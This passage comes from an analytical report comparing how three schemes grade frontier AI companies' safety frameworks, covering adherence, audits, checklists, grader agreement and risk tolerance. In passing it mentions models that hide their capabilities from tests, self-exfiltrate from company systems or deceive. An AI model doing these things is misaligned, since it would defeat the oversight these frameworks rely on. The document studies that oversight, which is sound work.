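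Someone else would fill in some of these cells differently. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) shows how hard such sorting is. It sorted 831 safety measures from 13 documents, including the paper behind SaferAI's scheme and the 2024 edition of the index, into 23 subcategories. Nearly a third of the measures went into two subcategories, "risk management" and "testing and auditing", that each overlapped with several others, and 16 measures didn't fit anywhere. The tables above include loose matches, such as counting safety research as a sign that a company has the skills to keep its promises, so the empty cells are more reliable than the full ones.

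The rubric has no criterion for privacy, watermarking, military contracts or lobbying, which all count in the index. It also has no criterion for stating a risk tolerance, which SaferAI scores.

### Adherence is scattered in SaferAI's scheme

SaferAI's scheme has no dimension for adherence. The closest matches are its governance criteria covering risk owners, internal audit, oversight by the board or another body, and protection for staff who report problems. Together, these make up about 10 of the 100 points under the weights that Stelling and colleagues publish.

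Adequate resources for safety staff count for even less. The main criterion, having an executive risk officer with sufficient resources, is worth 0.8 points.

Feasibility is almost absent from SaferAI's scheme. The closest match is the criterion on plans for assurance processes, worth 1.5 points, which requires a company to justify its belief that it will have these processes by the time it needs them. No company scores above 25% on it. On other criteria, an unrealistic promise can even help a company. If Harrow promised a trial every week but had staff for only one a month, its SaferAI score could rise, while its feasibility grade on the rubric should fall.

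Outside checks do better, although SaferAI spreads them over all four dimensions and gives no subtotal. Together they are worth nearly 12 points, of which Anthropic earns about 4.5. These figures exclude outside verification of security and deployment safeguards, which SaferAI treats as an alternative to the company's own evidence. Scorers use whichever gets the higher mark, so a company with excellent outside verification could get full marks for its safeguards without describing them well.

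### Conduct is mostly in the index

Of the three schemes, only the index has had graders systematically examine what companies do. Its Risk Assessment and Current Harms domains, which cover completed tests and demonstrated outcomes, contain 15 of the 37 indicators and make up a third of the overall score.

But good conduct is different from adherence to a framework. Suppose neither Harrow nor Calder runs a trial before its next release. The panel would mark both down, although only Harrow promised a trial and so broke its framework. If Harrow also skipped an internal security check it had promised, the panel would probably never find out. The indicator closest to adherence concerns the Seoul commitments, and it is one of ten in its domain.

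The panel found gaps between policy and conduct, which is a good reason to grade conduct. But past conduct doesn't show what a company will do the first time a model crosses a threshold. A framework at least contains a public account of what the company says it will do, and outsiders can later hold the company to it.

### The same words with different meanings

In the rubric, "assurance" is about what outsiders can establish. SaferAI's "assurance processes" are methods for showing that a model with dangerous capabilities won't cause harm, such as examining its internal workings for signs of deception. A company can have either without the other. If Harrow proved its model safe by such a method but let nobody see the proof, it would have a good assurance process but poor assurance. Calder could have good assurance without any assurance processes, if it gave auditors complete access and they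 confirmed that it had no such method.

Stelling and colleagues use their term "assurance processes" inconsistently. In their glossary, they write that these processes can be thought of as safeguards against misuse or as ways of controlling a model, but in their results they treat them as measures against loss of control. The usage in the results fits their criteria better.

"Risk assessment" can mean a plan or a completed test. For Alaga and colleagues, it is the part of a framework in which a company outlines how it will test its models. In the index, it refers to tests that companies and outsiders have already run. A company could therefore have an excellent risk assessment section in its framework and still get an F for Risk Assessment from the index. SaferAI doesn't use the term for any of its dimensions and puts most of the testing under treatment.

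The meaning of "audit" also varies. In the rubric, auditors check whether a company has implemented its framework, while independent experts review whether the framework would work. SaferAI's definition of an audit can include both. Before comparing two companies' promises of an annual audit, a reader should find out what each auditor will examine.

### Searching for unknown risks and surviving them

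SaferAI gives up to 5 points for searching for unknown risks before release and another 1.25 for watching for new ones afterwards. No company scores above 10% on the search before release. Amazon and G42 suggest that their testers might come across new risks, but neither sets out to look for them.

The rubric has no indicator for such a search. Alaga and colleagues mention "unknown unknowns" as a reason robustness matters, but their robustness indicators mostly help a company cope with a danger it has failed to find.

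*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, which MIRI published as the view of Joe Collman, Joe Rogero and William Brewer rather than the whole institute, uses the analogy of someone crossing a minefield, who must avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and avoid stepping on those they can't yet detect. In this analogy, SaferAI's criterion rewards better detection, while the rubric's safety margins and redundancies protect against undetected mines. A company needs both because no search will find every danger. Collman and colleagues examined five frameworks from 2023 to 2025 and found that protection against undetected dangers was largely missing.

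### Would any scheme reward an answer to MIRI's questions?

Collman and colleagues say a framework should try to answer four questions, preferably with numbers. The table shows how each scheme would treat an answer.

| Question | Rubric | SaferAI | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the chance of failing to anticipate a dangerous capability? | Possible credit under robustness | Credit for searching, but not for estimating what the search misses | Up to the panellists |
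| What is the chance of failing to detect it? | Possible credit under robustness | Credit for thorough tests and safety margins | Credit for disclosing test methods |
| What is the chance of having no adequate mitigation? | Possible credit under credibility and feasibility | Credit for evidence that safeguards work | Up to the panellists |
| How much risk remains in total? | Possible credit under credibility | Credit for showing that each risk stays below the tolerance | Up to the panellists |

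Of the three schemes, SaferAI's comes closest to rewarding numerical estimates. At least four of its criteria, including those on residual risk and on evidence for security measures, call for confidence levels. Together they are worth just under 8 points. A grader using the rubric could also reward an estimate and the reasoning behind it, but none of the rubric's indicators requires an estimate.

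The question about detection matters because a company can easily treat a passed test as proof of safety. Suppose Harrow's new model has a 30% chance of being dangerous, and the trial catches four dangerous models in five and never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous is still 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.70), or about 8%, but Harrow's framework would treat it as below the threshold. Collman and colleagues find the same problem in real frameworks, and add the missing words "we believe" to Anthropic's statement that a safety standard is appropriate for its current models.

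For one SaferAI criterion, a company must justify why its testing methods set an upper limit on what attackers could get the model to do. But Collman and colleagues argue that tests provide only a lower limit, because someone may later find a better way to use the model, or the model may hide what it can do. If they are right, any such justification is unsound, yet scorers could still give it full marks. SaferAI also rewards safety margins, which reduce this problem, but a company still has to guess how large the margin should be.

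Even a perfect SaferAI score would not fully answer the last question, because its scorers look at each area of risk separately, whereas Collman and colleagues want the total, including risks that nobody has identified. Harrow's residual cyber risk was 0.76% a year. If it also estimated 0.5% for biological weapons and 0.5% for risks it has not identified, and these risks were independent, each figure would be below 1%, but the chance of at least one disaster would be about 1.75% a year.

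One objection is that such numbers would be guesses, especially the one for undiscovered risks, and could make a framework look more scientific than it is. Collman and colleagues reply that a company should publish its guesses so that others can dispute them, and point out that NASA often publishes estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure. The reply is persuasive if companies also publish their reasoning, because outsiders could learn very little from a figure such as 0.5% alone.

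None of the schemes reliably rewards a company for an honest answer that makes it look bad. If Harrow admitted that its total risk was ten times its tolerance, it could hardly get full marks from SaferAI for showing that its risk was below that tolerance. On the rubric, its transparency grade might rise while its credibility grade fell, and readers would see both. In the index, the panel would have to combine the two in one letter grade. Companies already have commercial reasons to avoid such estimates, so graders should give one mark for making the estimate and a separate mark for how low the risk is.

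### Compliance reviews and levels of assurance

None of this establishes whether companies follow their frameworks, and the International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) says implementation may be "mixed". Homewood and colleagues proposed compliance reviews to address this gap. In the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed, Anthropic and G42 promised to commission such a review about once a year.

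Such reviews check compliance rather than adequacy, so they can provide evidence for the rubric's compliance criterion but do little to answer MIRI's questions. A review in December also comes too late to stop Harrow from breaking its rules to release a model in March, so Homewood and colleagues consider when reviews should happen and how a finding of noncompliance should affect development and release.

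*Frontier AI Auditing* sets out "AI Assurance Levels" for how much confidence an audit deserves. The proposal covers the whole company and calls for continuous assurance that responds to changes in risk. Two auditors can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence, such as documents alone or documents and interviews, and a stated level would show graders the difference. "Assurance" here is close to the rubric's meaning and is unrelated to SaferAI's assurance processes.

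The schemes would also use an auditor's findings differently. Suppose an auditor reports that Harrow broke three of its promises. A grader using the rubric could lower Harrow's compliance grade, and the index's panel could take the report into account in several domains. SaferAI's scorers read only the framework, so Harrow would keep up to 2.5 points for promising the audit and lose nothing for the auditor's findings.

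## Is a checklist of elements enough, or must quality be graded?

A grader also needs a rule for turning what a company has written into a score. The grader can use an element checklist, marking each item as present or absent, or a graded rubric, judging the framework's quality on a scale. SaferAI's method falls between the two, because each of its 65 criteria has a checklist but scorers give a mark from 0% to 100%.

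### Checklists with one, nine and 42 items

The shortest checklist, used by trackers of the Seoul commitments, has one item: whether each signatory has published a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues name six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Even this check takes some judgment, since someone has to decide whether a document like IBM's summary of its existing practices counts as one.

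METR's list of common elements has nine items: capability thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards on deployment, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, tests that draw out a model's full capabilities, a timetable for tests, accountability, and a way of updating the framework. METR drew up the list in August 2024 by describing what the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in common. In the March 2025 version, METR used this description as a checklist, looking for the same components in nine newer frameworks. The three original companies were bound to do well on it, and it would have left out any element that only one of them had, however valuable.

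METR doesn't add up the elements or rank the companies. The table below shows totals calculated from METR's December 2025 edition beside SaferAI's scores.

| Company | METR's elements present (of 9) | SaferAI's overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% |
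| xAI | 6 | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 5 | 16% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% |

Broadly the same frameworks are weakest in both columns. But six companies tie at nine elements, even though Anthropic's SaferAI score is nearly twice Microsoft's. Counting elements can't separate companies once most of them have every element.

The UK government published the earlier list, of 42 recommended practices for developers, on 27 October 2023, shortly before its AI Safety Summit. Leading companies published their safety policies the same day at the Technology Secretary's request, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Most of these policies were not yet safety frameworks, since only Anthropic had published one.

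Four days later, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues published a review of six of them, *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*. Fifteen researchers gave each company two points for each practice it met, one for each it "maybe" met, and none for each it failed. They converted the resulting percentages into letter grades. Anthropic got 82% (a B), Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75% (a C), OpenAI 74% (a C), Amazon 58% (an E) and Meta 48% (an F).

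Anthropic got the top result, with 69 of 84 points, or 82%. The review describes this as meeting 82% of the practices, but Anthropic could have got the same score by clearly meeting 34 practices and maybe meeting one more, or by clearly meeting only 27 and maybe meeting the other 15. It also lost points because it seems to have misread a question about training data as one about users' data, so its score partly reflects how well it answered the government's letter.

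MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) judges the companies' policies much more harshly than a B suggests. It says "none are close to adequate", though some were importantly better than others. The two judgments are compatible because the researchers compared each policy with a list, while MIRI's author asked whether the policies were enough. The same author thought most of the government's requests were fine but found some things "glaringly missing", such as independent risk assessments, and a company can't lose points for lacking something that isn't on the list.

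### Criteria that require a judgment of quality

Titus (2024), in the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, proposed nine criteria for a robust framework. The company should:

1. cover the full range of catastrophic risks, including unknown future ones;
2. state how much risk it accepts, in terms of likelihood and severity;
3. define capability levels and risk thresholds clearly, with numbers where possible;
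4. describe in detail how it will test its models;
5. commit in advance to particular mitigations at each threshold;
6. choose mitigations that would effectively address the risks;
7. set up governance that ensures it keeps its commitments;
8. update the framework regularly;
9. publish most test results and methods for models above the lowest level of risk.

Some of these, such as the eighth, would work as checklist items. The sixth would not, and Titus calls it perhaps the most important and difficult part of a framework to evaluate.

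Titus applied the criteria to Anthropic's and OpenAI's first frameworks in prose, without giving grades. OpenAI had said that mitigations would bring any model that reached "critical" risk back down to "high" or lower. One sign of critical autonomy was a model's ability to "self-exfiltrate", or copy itself out of the company's systems despite their security. Titus objected that the other mitigations would be useless against such a model, so a company should not train or keep one that comes close to this threshold. A grader using a checklist would still have credited OpenAI with a threshold, a mitigation and a limit on development.

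Alaga and colleagues turned such judgments into grades. Each grade in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* reflects how far the framework satisfies a criterion, how much room for improvement is left, and whether the company's effort matches the stakes. A grade of B therefore means something different here than in the 2023 review, where it meant 80% to 90% of the points. A framework could include every element on a list and still get a D if it still needed major improvements.

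### One clause, scored three ways

Suppose Calder, the imaginary developer whose only safeguard is "appropriate mitigations", adds this sentence to its framework: "We may consider pausing training if safeguards prove insufficient."

METR would probably count Calder's sentence as a condition for halting development, which is one of the elements on its list. It credited NVIDIA with that element for referring to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". G42 got the same credit for a much firmer rule that it must pause development if it can't reach the required level of security. On the 2023 review's scale, Calder's sentence fits "maybe meets best practice" well and would get one point out of 84.

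SaferAI's criterion on pausing has a three-item checklist: the company should commit to pausing if its safeguards fall short, explain how it would pause before the risk became unacceptable, and explain how it would withdraw a model it had already released. Calder offers a weak version of the first item and nothing on the others. A mark of 10% seems right, and would add about 0.3 points to Calder's overall score, out of the 3.25 available for this criterion.

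Graders using the A to F rubric judge the whole framework, so one sentence is only part of their evidence. This sentence would count against Calder on credibility, because it doesn't oblige the company to do anything, and on transparency, because a reader can't tell what "insufficient" means or who decides. Calder's grade for feasibility would stay high.

The differences between the methods are clearer if Calder changes the wording. The marks below are illustrative, and another grader might reasonably set some of them one step higher or lower.

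| Calder's wording | Present or absent | 2023 review (0 to 2) | SaferAI's criterion on pausing | Credibility, if the rest of the framework were similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We may consider pausing training if safeguards prove insufficient." | Present | 1 | 10% | F |
| "We will pause training if safeguards prove insufficient." | Present | 2 | 25% or 50% | D |
| "We will pause training within a day if outside testers get past our filters, withdraw any released version, and resume only after the testers have failed for a month." | Present | 2 | 75% | B |
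| The same rule, but only for models that can design and produce a new pathogen with no human help | Present | 2 | 75% | F |

The marks in the first column are the same for every version, and those in the second stop changing once Calder writes "will". SaferAI's scorers reward the extra detail in the third version, but they would have little reason to give the fourth a lower mark on this criterion, because it is just as firm and detailed. A grader judging credibility would notice that a much weaker model could already help a novice make a known pathogen, and that Calder would keep training such a model. But that grader needs to know some biology, while the other methods require much less expertise.

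xAI's criterion for deploying a model includes a precise but lax condition, which requires a dishonesty rate below 50% on the honesty benchmark MASK. METR correctly counts xAI among the companies with conditions for halting deployment, but a model that was dishonest 49% of the time would meet this condition.

Stelling and colleagues concede that SaferAI's scoring has the same limitation. For example, a company could score well for promising an outside audit and then choose auditors with too little expertise or independence. They also argue that a low score probably means the framework, taken at face value, describes inadequate risk management. A high score doesn't mean the risk management is adequate, so low scores deserve more confidence than high ones.

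### Do graders agree more when they use a checklist?

The usual argument for yes/no items is that different graders will reach the same answer. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used such items in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* to score 16 companies on promises the companies made in 2023 and 2024. They split eight commitments into 30 indicators and gave a company one point for each indicator that its public documents showed it had met. They argue that narrower criteria leave less room for subjective judgment, and that scorers can concentrate on a single dividing line.

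They concede that yes/no scoring is "potentially reductive". It also still requires judgment. One of their indicators is whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, which is hardly easier to decide than a letter grade. Wang and colleagues found that their scorers disagreed, so they wrote more specific criteria. This suggests that graders agree more when an item is specific, and the number of possible marks may matter less.

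A yes/no scale can exaggerate a small disagreement. If one grader decides that "may consider pausing" is too weak to count and another accepts it, their scores for Calder will differ by a whole item. On SaferAI's scale, the same two graders might choose 0% and 10%.

Simple agreement rates also flatter checklists. METR found three of its nine elements in all twelve frameworks, and two graders would agree on items like these without reading very carefully. Statisticians often correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

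κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two graders each tick 90 of 100 items and agree on 84 of them. If they had ticked at random at that rate, they would still have agreed on about 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the items. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In this case, an agreement rate of 84% is barely better than chance.

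The reviews of companies' safety policies give more detail on how scorers resolved disagreements than on how often they disagreed. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues had at least two people assign and check every score, but neither their review nor SaferAI's study reports how often scorers differed. Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable evaluators might disagree about whether a passage satisfies a checklist item. Alaga and colleagues expect the same problem with their letter grades, especially in the middle of the scale. A fair test would have separate groups grade the same frameworks without conferring, some with a checklist and some with a rubric. It would treat a C against a D as a smaller disagreement than an A against an F.

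Language models could make either method faster. Wang and colleagues used a script to query Perplexity, an AI search service, about what each company had done under each indicator. They then read the linked sources, searched by hand as well, and assigned the scores themselves. Dividing the work this way suits a checklist, because much of the work is finding the relevant passage.

A model could also do the scoring and might give the same mark every time, but consistent marks can still be wrong, as they would be if the model always gave Calder's fourth wording a high mark. Anyone relying on such scores should compare them with experts' independent judgments and include some well-written clauses with badly placed thresholds in the test.

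### Cheap to use, and cheap to satisfy

Checklists certainly take less work. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues produced 252 marks in four days, while SaferAI's team wrote a justification for every mark it gave. Readers can also edit any mark in the review's public spreadsheet and see how the totals change.

A company can also easily act on the result. For example, the review found that no company had met the practice of preparing for the worst cases of misuse, including by rapidly withdrawing a model. The obvious next step is to write a plan for doing so. By contrast, Alaga and colleagues concede in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* that their grades show a company what to improve but not how. They defend their abstract criteria partly on the grounds that nobody can yet specify precisely what a high-quality framework contains. That defence is fair, because a detailed list fixes an answer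 before anyone has good evidence for it.

A company can follow clear advice without becoming any safer. Calder needs only one sentence to get credit for a pause condition. Suppose that half of all frameworks are good, and that 90% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones have such a sentence. A framework without it has only a 20% chance of being good, since 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2. A framework with it has a 60% chance, not much better than the 50% the grader started with. If every company with a bad framework then reads the checklist and adds the sentence, the 60% falls to about 47%, and the tick is no longer a sign of quality.

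Vague checklist items can be too easy to meet. All six companies in the 2023 review met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety", and Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues suggest that the government may have worded it too broadly. More precise items help, but they have risks too. Titus wants companies to put numbers on their thresholds where they can, yet warns that developers might "check the boxes" instead of using their judgment about when a model has become dangerous, and that the boxes may quickly become obsolete.

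### Choosing a method

A checklist is enough to establish whether a company has done something at all. It suits the Seoul commitments, a first look at many companies, and laws that list what a framework must contain. It also works well for finding serious gaps, because a reader can see without a panel of experts that a framework has no condition for stopping.

SaferAI's kind of scoring is more useful for comparing companies that already have most of the elements, and for working out what each should write next. A regulator, or anyone else who has to decide whether a framework would keep risk acceptable, needs graded judgments from people with the expertise to challenge a threshold. Those people are scarce, so junior staff or a language model could go through the checklist first and pull out the relevant passages. The experts could then grade only the few that matter most, such as the thresholds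 and the conditions for a pause. They should grade separately before they confer, and publish how much their grades differed.

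## Where does risk tolerance appear, and how much does it count?

Experts can't judge whether a threshold is too high until they know how much risk is too much. A risk tolerance is the company's own statement of the most risk it will accept. Campos and colleagues want companies to set it first and derive their thresholds and safeguards from it. None of the twelve companies that SaferAI assessed has stated a complete risk tolerance, and the three schemes treat this gap very differently.

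### From a scenario to a number

For the risk that criminals use its model to attack large companies, Harrow could state its tolerance in three ways:

1. Our model must never help criminals carry out a devastating attack on a large company.
2. The chance that our model helps criminals carry out such an attack must stay below 1% a year.
3. The chance that our model helps criminals cause more than $500 million in damage must stay below 1% a year.

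Harrow couldn't honestly guarantee the first version for any capable model, though it sounds the strictest. Its staff would have to decide in private how small a chance is acceptable. The second and third versions both make that decision public, but only the third settles what counts as devastating.

Campos and colleagues prefer the third form but accept the second while methods are immature. Their example of the second is a 10% annual limit on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Both forms include a probability, so Harrow's first version wouldn't meet their definition.

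They describe the third form as probability multiplied by severity, which could mislead a company that took it literally. A 1% chance of $500 million in damage has an expected cost of $5 million. So does a 0.001% chance of $500 billion in damage, which could cripple a country. A limit on expected cost would treat the two as equal, so a company does better to set a maximum probability for each level of severity.

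A tolerance also differs from a pass mark on a test. In its August 2025 framework, xAI (2025) set two "risk acceptance criteria" for deploying a model. One is the lax 50% limit on dishonesty on the MASK benchmark, and the other requires the model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. These numbers are precise, but they don't specify how likely a disaster is allowed to be, so Stelling and colleagues count them as key risk indicators. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

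### What regulators demand of nuclear plants and aircraft

Older industries have numerical limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in 1,000,000 is "broadly acceptable". Between the two limits, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

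Ziosi and colleagues give the unit as a plant-year (one plant operating for one year), but the British limits apply to the yearly risk of death for any one person outside the site, not to the chance that the plant kills somebody. This matters when applying the figures to AI, because a nuclear accident mostly threatens people who live nearby, while some AI risks threaten everyone. If a model exposed eight billion people to a 1 in 1,000,000 risk of death each year, each person's risk would be at the "broadly acceptable" limit, but the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths a year.

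The US aviation regulator limits failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely to less than one per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues convert this to one catastrophe in 114,155 years, which assumes a single aircraft that never stops flying.

Some critics want limits of this kind for AI. The Future of Life Institute quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who asks companies to prove they can reduce the yearly risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million. He says this is in line with requirements for nuclear reactors, and that companies admit the risk could be one in ten or even one in three. One in ten is ten million times Russell's limit. His limit is also 10,000 times stricter than the upper British one, so a "nuclear standard" for AI is unclear unless it specifies which event it covers and whose risk it measures.

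### Where each scheme puts it

Graders using the rubric by Alaga and colleagues must decide for themselves what "an acceptable level" of risk is. Two graders could agree that Harrow's residual risk from cyberattacks is 0.76% a year, yet one could give it a B for credibility because they would accept 1%, and the other an E because they would accept only 0.01%. A compromise grade of C or D would represent neither view. If Harrow stated a tolerance, it might get some credit for clarity or for explaining its reasons, but both of those belong to transparency.

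SaferAI's scheme scores risk tolerance explicitly. Setting a tolerance counts for 35% of the analysis and evaluation dimension, which counts for 25% of the total, so it is worth 8.75 points out of 100. Stelling and colleagues divide 80% of those points equally among three criteria, one for each form of tolerance that Harrow could choose. The remaining 20% is for the process, meaning whether the company consulted regulators or the public and whether it justified any departure from the norms of other industries.

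A more precise tolerance also earns the credit for the less precise forms:

| What a company's framework contains | Score for risk tolerance | Points out of 100 overall |
|---|---|---|
| A perfectly described scenario for every risk | 27% | 2.3 |
| The same, with a probability | 53% | 4.7 |
| Numbers for both severity and probability | 80% | 7.0 |
| The same, plus a perfect process | 100% | 8.75 |

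SaferAI's scheme awards these points mainly for stating a limit clearly, and the amount of risk the company accepts hardly affects them. Suppose Calder announced that it would accept a 10% chance each year of causing a million deaths. If it stated a limit this clearly for every risk, it could earn 7 of the 8.75 points. It might lose 0.9 points for failing to justify a limit so far above those in other industries. By contrast, a grader using the rubric could give Calder an F for credibility, since no reasonable person would call that risk acceptable.

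The Safety Frameworks domain counts for a sixth of the index's overall score, and risk tolerance is part of one of its four indicators. If the indicators have equal weight and risk tolerance makes up 35% of its indicator, as in SaferAI's scheme, it counts for 1/6 × 1/4 × 0.35, or about 1.5% of the total. A company whose mark for risk tolerance rose from zero to full would gain about 0.06 on the index's scale from 0 to 4.0. The real figure depends on the weights the panellists use.

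### No company gives a probability

Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve companies 0% on the criterion that requires numbers for probability and severity together. No company got more than 10% for attaching a probability to a scenario.

| Company | Described tolerance | Scenario with a probability | Score for risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 75% | 10% | 22% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 10% | 16% |
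| xAI | 50% | 0% | 13% |
| Magic | 25% | 10% | 9% |
| Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Microsoft | 25% | 0% | 7% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 0% | 4% |
| Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA | 10% | 0% | 3% |

Meta scores highest because it describes the outcomes it wants to prevent in each area of risk, such as widespread economic damage from fraud and scams. Its 10% score for probability is generous, since Meta only hopes that publishing its approach will encourage research on measuring risks and benefits.

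OpenAI and xAI put numbers on severity. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's figures are much lower, at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion, but which company is more cautious also depends on the probability of harm each would accept. For example, a developer that accepts a 5% chance a year of 100 deaths accepts five expected deaths a year, while one that accepts a 0.01% chance a year of 5,000 deaths accepts 0.5. We can't make this comparison for OpenAI and xAI because OpenAI does not say what chance of severe harm it would accept, and xAI refers only to a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk".

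Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either part of the phrase. It is candid that its misalignment thresholds are exploratory and therefore have no explicit acceptance criteria, but this leaves the company with no stated limit on one of the most serious risks.

NVIDIA and Cohere both measure risk, but each scores 3% on risk tolerance because neither clearly states the highest risk it would accept. NVIDIA multiplies likelihood, severity and observability to give each hazard a score, and Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of harms from low to very high.

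Every company scores below 25%, partly because of the weights. A company that described its tolerance well enough to score 90% for description, but gave no probabilities and no account of its process, would score 24% overall. Meta's 75% for description contributes 20 of its 22 percentage points overall. Stelling and colleagues say in their summary that thresholds often lack measurable conditions, "quantitative or qualitative". That is fair to Naver or Cohere but harsh on Meta, whose scenarios are fairly specific.

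The weights could just as well be too generous, since a scenario without a probability doesn't meet Campos and colleagues' definition of a risk tolerance. By that definition, all twelve companies would score close to zero. In an essay for MIRI, Collman and colleagues similarly found that none of five frameworks stated an acceptable level of residual risk. The lack of probabilities is therefore a firmer finding than any of the percentages.

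### Why xAI fell from 57% to 13%

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a score sheet that used SaferAI's criteria and weights. xAI had the highest score for risk tolerance at 57%, compared with 24% for Meta and 16% for OpenAI. In their later paper, Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 13%.

| Criterion | July 2025 | Later paper |
|---|---|---|
| Described tolerance | 90% | 50% |
| Scenario with a probability | 75% | 0% |
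| Numbers for both severity and probability | 50% | 0% |
| Process for setting the tolerance | 0% | 0% |
| Score for risk tolerance | 57% | 13% |

xAI changed its framework between the two assessments. The July score dates from the time of the draft that xAI (2025) published in February, while the later paper covers the version of August 2025. But the change of text probably explains little of the fall. Stelling and colleagues list the changes that lowered xAI's scores, such as weaker commitments to outside testing, and none concerns risk tolerance. Their equivalent list for Google DeepMind does include a lower mark for tolerance. Their notes on xAI also still quote a sentence from the draft, and it contains the same phrase, "foreseeable and non-trivial risk".

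Stricter scoring is the better explanation for xAI's drop from 90% to 50%. The criteria required a tolerance covering "most" risks in July and "all" risks in the later paper. xAI has a tolerance for malicious use but none for loss of control, the other area its framework covers, so this change could account for the drop.

It can't explain the drop from 75% to 0%. The later scorers gave xAI nothing for probability because it had not defined "non-trivial". The July sheet includes no reasons for its marks, but its scorers were evidently more lenient. The later mark seems right, since a non-trivial risk could be one in a hundred or one in a million.

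Other companies' marks fell too, although Stelling and colleagues say that only xAI and Google DeepMind updated their frameworks during the analysis. Meta's mark for describing its risk tolerance fell from 90% to 75%. Anthropic's and OpenAI's marks for describing their capability thresholds each fell from 90% to 50%.

Stelling and colleagues write that they keep their methodology fixed over time so that readers can track each company's progress, but these marks show that readers can't do so between July 2025 and the later paper. The difference also affects the rankings. With its old score for tolerance, xAI would have scored almost four points higher overall and tied with Google DeepMind at 20%.

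### Capability thresholds as a substitute

Companies mostly set thresholds for a model's capabilities, above which it needs stronger safeguards, rather than limits on the risk itself. Every policy in METR's original survey of August 2024 used capability thresholds. These are more practical than risk limits because a company can test a model's capabilities before release but can't directly observe its yearly chance of causing a disaster.

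The drawback, as Ziosi and colleagues explain, is that capability is only a proxy for risk. It shows that harm is possible but leaves out much of what determines how likely the harm is, such as how many people are trying to cause it. Harrow assumed that twenty criminal groups a year would try to use its model. If forty tried instead, with the same model and safeguards, the model's test score wouldn't change, so Harrow's capability threshold would trigger nothing. But the residual risk would double from 0.76% to about 1.5% a year, exceeding Harrow's tolerance of 1%.

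A company can reduce this problem by monitoring the outside world as well as its models. SaferAI has a criterion for this, and nine of the twelve companies score 10% or less on it. Google DeepMind scores highest, at 50%, because it also considers information that doesn't come from testing the model.

Capability thresholds also work poorly for harms that performance tests don't reveal. Ziosi and colleagues give risks to fundamental rights as an example. Numerical tolerances wouldn't solve this either, because there is no agreed way to quantify the severity of a rights violation.

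### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

Some companies judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a baseline. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a competitor had released an equally dangerous model without them, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small. Meta's thresholds apply only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to the tools already available, including open-weight models, which anyone can download. Google DeepMind added a clause on marginal risk in the third version of its framework, which is partly why Stelling and colleagues lowered its mark for risk tolerance.

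The idea is reasonable for a single decision. If criminals can already download a model that plans attacks as well as Harrow's does, withholding Harrow's model prevents few attacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also argues that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage when its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards.

A limit on marginal risk can let total risk build up when many companies apply it in turn. Suppose that ten releases each add 0.3 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster, and that each company measures its model against the one before. A rule that allows up to 0.5 points of marginal risk would permit all ten, and the total risk would rise by three points. The fourth release would already push the total past a tolerance of 1%. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, because risk across the industry can rise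 without anyone detecting it.

Their paper describes a comparable rule in European transport, where a new system may not introduce more risk than the existing state of the art. Under that rule the baseline can only stay level or improve, whereas a rule that permits small increases in risk lets the baseline get worse every time. AI companies also choose different baselines, such as human performance, their own previous model or a competitor's model. Two companies could therefore report the same marginal risk for models that differ greatly in absolute risk.

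A fixed baseline, such as the risk in a particular year before the models existed, would prevent the gradual rise. But a company would need to decide how much risk above that baseline to accept, and that limit would be a risk tolerance.

### The EU Code and the frameworks of 2026

The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to requiring a tolerance than the state laws do. For each systemic risk, a company that signs must define in advance how it will decide whether the risk is acceptable, and justify its method. The method normally uses measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company must also leave a safety margin for errors in its assessment.

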